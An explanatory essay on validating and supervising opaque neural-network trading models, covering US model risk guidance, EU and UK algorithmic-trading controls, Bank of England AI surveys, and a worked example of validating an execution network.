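The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), keeps the principle of effective challenge and divides validation into three kinds of work. A review of conceptual soundness examines whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when markets, products or clients change.

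The new text says little about explanation. It says that examining a model's theory may be impractical, and suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. On a plain reading, a bank could compare its neural network with a simpler model instead of calculating attributions.

An earlier OCC handbook booklet was more specific. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that the booklet told examiners to consider whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use, and to check whether banks took explainability into account when they rated a model's risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the booklet as withdrawn, so American guidance on explainability is now less detailed than it was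 in 2021.

The agencies also state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A validator who wants to hold back a profitable model may therefore find it harder to win the argument by citing the supervisors.

The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. That includes a neural network that forecasts prices, but not rule-based software that uses no such theory, so the guidance probably would not have covered Knight's order router.

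The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, though they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems. This exclusion covers programs like TradingAgents. The order-book model that Mohl and colleagues studied is harder to classify, because it predicts the next message but can also generate artificial order flow. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

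### Trading firms that are not banks

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if their models are unusually numerous or complex. It does not normally apply to hedge funds and proprietary trading firms, because they are not banks. Under the guidance, a bank that lends to a hedge fund would be expected to validate its own model of the fund's risk, but no one would be expected to validate the fund's trading model.

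Other American rules do apply to these firms. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed preset financial limits. Some proprietary trading firms are registered as brokers and must do this themselves, while hedge funds usually trade through a broker that does it for them. Hedge fund managers also have duties to their clients under the Investment Advisers Act, which the SEC used against Two Sigma. None of these rules requires a firm to explain why its model made a particular forecast.

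In 2015 the US futures regulator proposed a rule that would have given officials access to trading firms' source code. Firms objected that their most valuable secrets could leak, and the regulator dropped the plan in 2020.

### Limits and off switches in Europe

European law regulates algorithmic trading directly, whether or not the firm is a bank. The main duties come from MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, and a detailed regulation, Delegated Regulation 2017/589. Britain carried both into its own rules when it left the EU.

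| Duty | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test new or substantially changed algorithms away from the live market |
| Launch | Set limits on the instruments, venues, orders and positions involved |
| Order controls | Block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set limits |
| Monitoring | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency stop | Be able to cancel all unfilled orders on every venue immediately |
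| Annual review | Validate the systems, including with twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months |

A firm can do all of this even if nobody can interpret its network. The regulation requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and supervisors can demand a description of a trading strategy, its limits and its tests. But a description such as "the network forecasts the midpoint from order book data, and the system buys when the forecast exceeds the cost" does not explain why the system made a particular purchase.

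Proprietary firms that use high-frequency techniques need authorisation under these rules. Hedge funds more often come under them indirectly, through brokers that must limit and monitor the orders of clients with direct access to an exchange.

An incident at Citigroup in London shows why the order controls matter even when the algorithm works. In May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024, partly because no control had rejected the whole order.

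Supervisors have also examined trading firms that had not had an accident, as the Dutch did in 2023. In August 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported on algorithmic trading controls at proprietary firms. It found gaps in documentation, and compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to question the traders. This lack of knowledge matters more as models become harder to understand, because staff who cannot follow a rule-based algorithm are unlikely to ask good questions about a neural network.

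The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for trading models. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, and the financial uses on that list are scoring individuals' credit and assessing and pricing their life and health insurance. Forecasting share prices is not listed. The Act mainly protects people about whom a system makes decisions, such as loan applicants, and a company on the other side of a share trade is not in that position.

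The Act could still help a firm that builds trading agents from someone else's language model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for companies that supply such models includes a form for documenting them. The firm may learn something about the model's training from this form, but not whether the reasons an agent gives for buying Apple reflect how it made the decision.

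### How well British firms say they understand their AI

Svetlova and Arnoldi cite a survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that used AI or planned to use it, 34% said they understood it completely and 46% said they understood it partially. The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers.

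About 100 of the survey's 118 respondents were using AI or planning to, so each percentage point represents about one firm. Among firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The most common was feature importance, which ranks inputs by how much they matter overall, at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. These figures imply that at least half of the firms with an explanation method did not claim complete understanding, and they may have been more realistic than the firms that did.

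The results provide little information about trading desks. The respondents included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The other 31 were lenders, investment and capital markets firms, and a mixed group that included exchanges and payment companies. The survey also covered AI across the whole firm, and the largest share of uses was in operations and IT.

The Bank of England published its next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the survey's 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% two years earlier, though the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. These firms named limited transparency as one of the main constraints on using AI from outside suppliers. For the most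 important of these systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Data controls before launch were more common than monitoring afterwards, but trading models need the monitoring more because their markets keep changing.

Of the full-survey respondents, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades or make other high-impact decisions, even counting their plans. The headline of Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, seems right about agents. But a network that forecasts prices for an ordinary trading program may not count as an agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how many neural networks are used in trading.

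British supervisors have not responded with new rules for AI. A week before the survey, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and said that existing rules were sufficient. Some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes that the FCA also accepts that firms may be unable to explain complex AI in technical detail, although the FCA was discussing explanations for consumers. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

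### Validating an execution network

Suppose the London arm of a large US bank wants a neural network to carry out clients' orders in European shares. A client might ask the bank to sell 100,000 shares by the close. Every minute, the network would decide how many to sell, based on the time and shares left, the spread, the order book and recent volume. The bank currently spreads such a sale over the day on a fixed schedule based on normal trading volume. Head office applies the American guidance, and the London arm also has to follow the British trading rules.

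The validator starts with the network's documentation, which should state its purpose, such as executing orders of up to 5% of a share's daily volume in 200 large companies. It should also list the network's data and inputs, the simpler designs the quants tried, and known weaknesses, such as training data that includes no trading halts. The quants can write all this without knowing why the network made a particular trade.

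The validator then asks what the network would do if the data feed froze, which input would do the most harm if it were wrong, and why a fixed schedule is not good enough. The validator also asks how the network responds to the spread, so the quants vary the spread for a typical midday order and leave the other inputs unchanged.

| Spread, in cents | Shares sold in the next minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
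| 2 | 220 |
| 4 | 180 |
| 8 | 600 |

The network sells more slowly as selling becomes more expensive, which is sensible, but speeds up when the spread reaches eight cents. At midday, a spread that wide usually means something is wrong, and a rushed sale would be costly. The quants find that such spreads occurred in the training data mostly just before the close, when the network had to finish its orders. After they retrain it without the last ten minutes of each day, it no longer speeds up at eight cents.

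The quants could have found and fixed the jump by testing alone, or the bank could have blocked fast selling at wide spreads. The explanation is useful because it shows the validator where else to look. For example, very high volume may also have occurred mostly near the close, so the network's response to it needs the same check. A validator who had seen only the table might have approved the network once the quants fixed its response to wide spreads.

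Before live trading, engineers run the network in a test environment with twice the usual peak number of messages. They enter far too large orders to see whether the controls reject them, and they practise cancelling all orders. The compliance team gets a short description of the strategy and checks the simulated orders for signs of spoofing. These tests don't require anyone to explain the network's weights.

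If the network passes, the bank approves a trial with tight limits. For four weeks a computer assigns each of 500 orders a day at random to the network or the old schedule. Traders do not choose, because they might send the easy orders to whichever method they prefer. The network's 5,000 orders turn out 1.5 basis points cheaper on average than the schedule's 5,000, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. If the cost of an order typically varies by 30 basis points, the standard error of the difference is

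30 × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.6 basis points.

The improvement is 2.5 standard errors, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. It is worth $150 on a $1 million order.

The validator recommends approval on several conditions. The network may trade only the 200 stocks in its documents, and no order may exceed 5% of daily volume. If the spread rises above five times its normal level, trading reverts to the old schedule. The trader on duty can also switch to it without asking the quants, just as ATD's trader could press the red button.

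Retraining needs its own condition because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, existing guidelines do not make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. If the quants retrain the network every month, its weights change but its code does not. The bank could run every new version on 1,000 stored market situations and require a new review if the selling speed changes by more than a tenth in more than 50 of them. This test would catch large changes in behaviour without anyone having to explain them, provided the stored situations include unusual ones.

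After approval, the bank keeps a random tenth of orders on the old schedule for comparison. Even so, a cost difference of 1.5 basis points would reach two standard errors only after about 18,000 orders, or seven weeks of trading. The network could therefore lose its advantage in March without the bank noticing until May. Tracking trading costs also won't stop a sudden fault, so the bank needs an automatic limit, such as switching to the old schedule whenever the network gets too far ahead of it.

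| Step | Does anyone have to explain the network? |
|---|---|
| Documents on purpose, data and design | Only how the quants built it |
| Review of the design | Partly, to decide what else to test |
| Load tests, order limits, emergency stop | No |
| Briefing for compliance staff | In general terms |
| Trial against the old schedule | No |
| Check after retraining | Only if its behaviour changes |
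| Daily monitoring and limits | No |
| A client's complaint about one order | Yes, if the client wants a reason |

A safe stop also requires more than cancelling orders. If the network fails at three o'clock with 40,000 shares unsold, the client still wants to sell them. The bank therefore has to keep the old schedule working and practise switching to it, even if the network has done better than that schedule for years.

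### Can testing take the place of understanding?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls short of explainability standards if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its output, keep people involved, install circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions, and be ready to withdraw it quickly. These are their own views, not an official position of the BIS.

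They have two good reasons. A ban on opaque models would deprive banks and their clients of models that work better. Explanation methods are also often unreliable, and there is no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct, so a strict duty to explain could produce a file of convincing attributions without making the model any safer. The paper also points out that current guidelines, ironically, demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because opacity raises a model's risk rating.

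The proposal is narrow because it would apply only to models with a limited "explainability gap". The paper offers no way to measure that gap, and models with a small gap have the least need of an exemption. The performance test could also be hard to pass. The execution network in the example had an advantage of 2.5 standard errors after 10,000 orders, and a supervisor could reasonably decide that this was not a clear advantage.

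Some authorities are stricter. According to the same paper, the United Arab Emirates' central bank says a firm must not consider an outside supplier's model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Canada's 2023 draft guideline expected validators to ensure that the people concerned could understand a model. According to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system* (2025), the Swiss supervisor FINMA makes explainability one of its key points for banks and warns that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce.

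FINMA's objection implies that a validator cannot effectively challenge an opaque network. The execution example suggests otherwise, since the validator found a serious flaw from four inputs and four outputs and had it corrected. But the validator asked about the spread because traders already know that spreads matter, and could easily have missed a flaw that appears only when five inputs take an unusual combination of values. With a short formula, a validator can look for such a flaw without first guessing the combination.

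A readable formula keeps this advantage even when the network comes with attributions, because they too describe the network only in the cases someone chose to examine. A supervisor who insists on full understanding should therefore ask for a simpler model, as the paper says insurers' supervisors sometimes recommend, instead of accepting a complex one with a longer report.

How strict a supervisor should be depends partly on how quickly mistakes become visible and whether the firm can limit the losses from them. An execution network's results are known by the end of the day, and the bank can limit each order. A model that calculates how much capital a bank needs against its loans may seem accurate for years until a recession reveals its errors. For capital models, the paper suggests allowing opaque ones only for certain exposures or setting a floor on the capital requirement.

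Trading models can have the same problem. Suppose a network learns to sell options that pay out only in a crash. Its monitoring reports are excellent because it earns a little in most months. An automatic stop may be useless once prices have jumped, and the firm's tests would also look good unless they included a crash similar to the one that eventually happens. A supervisor has good reason to demand either a clear explanation of where the profits come from or a limit on the options sold that is low enough for the firm to survive the worst case.
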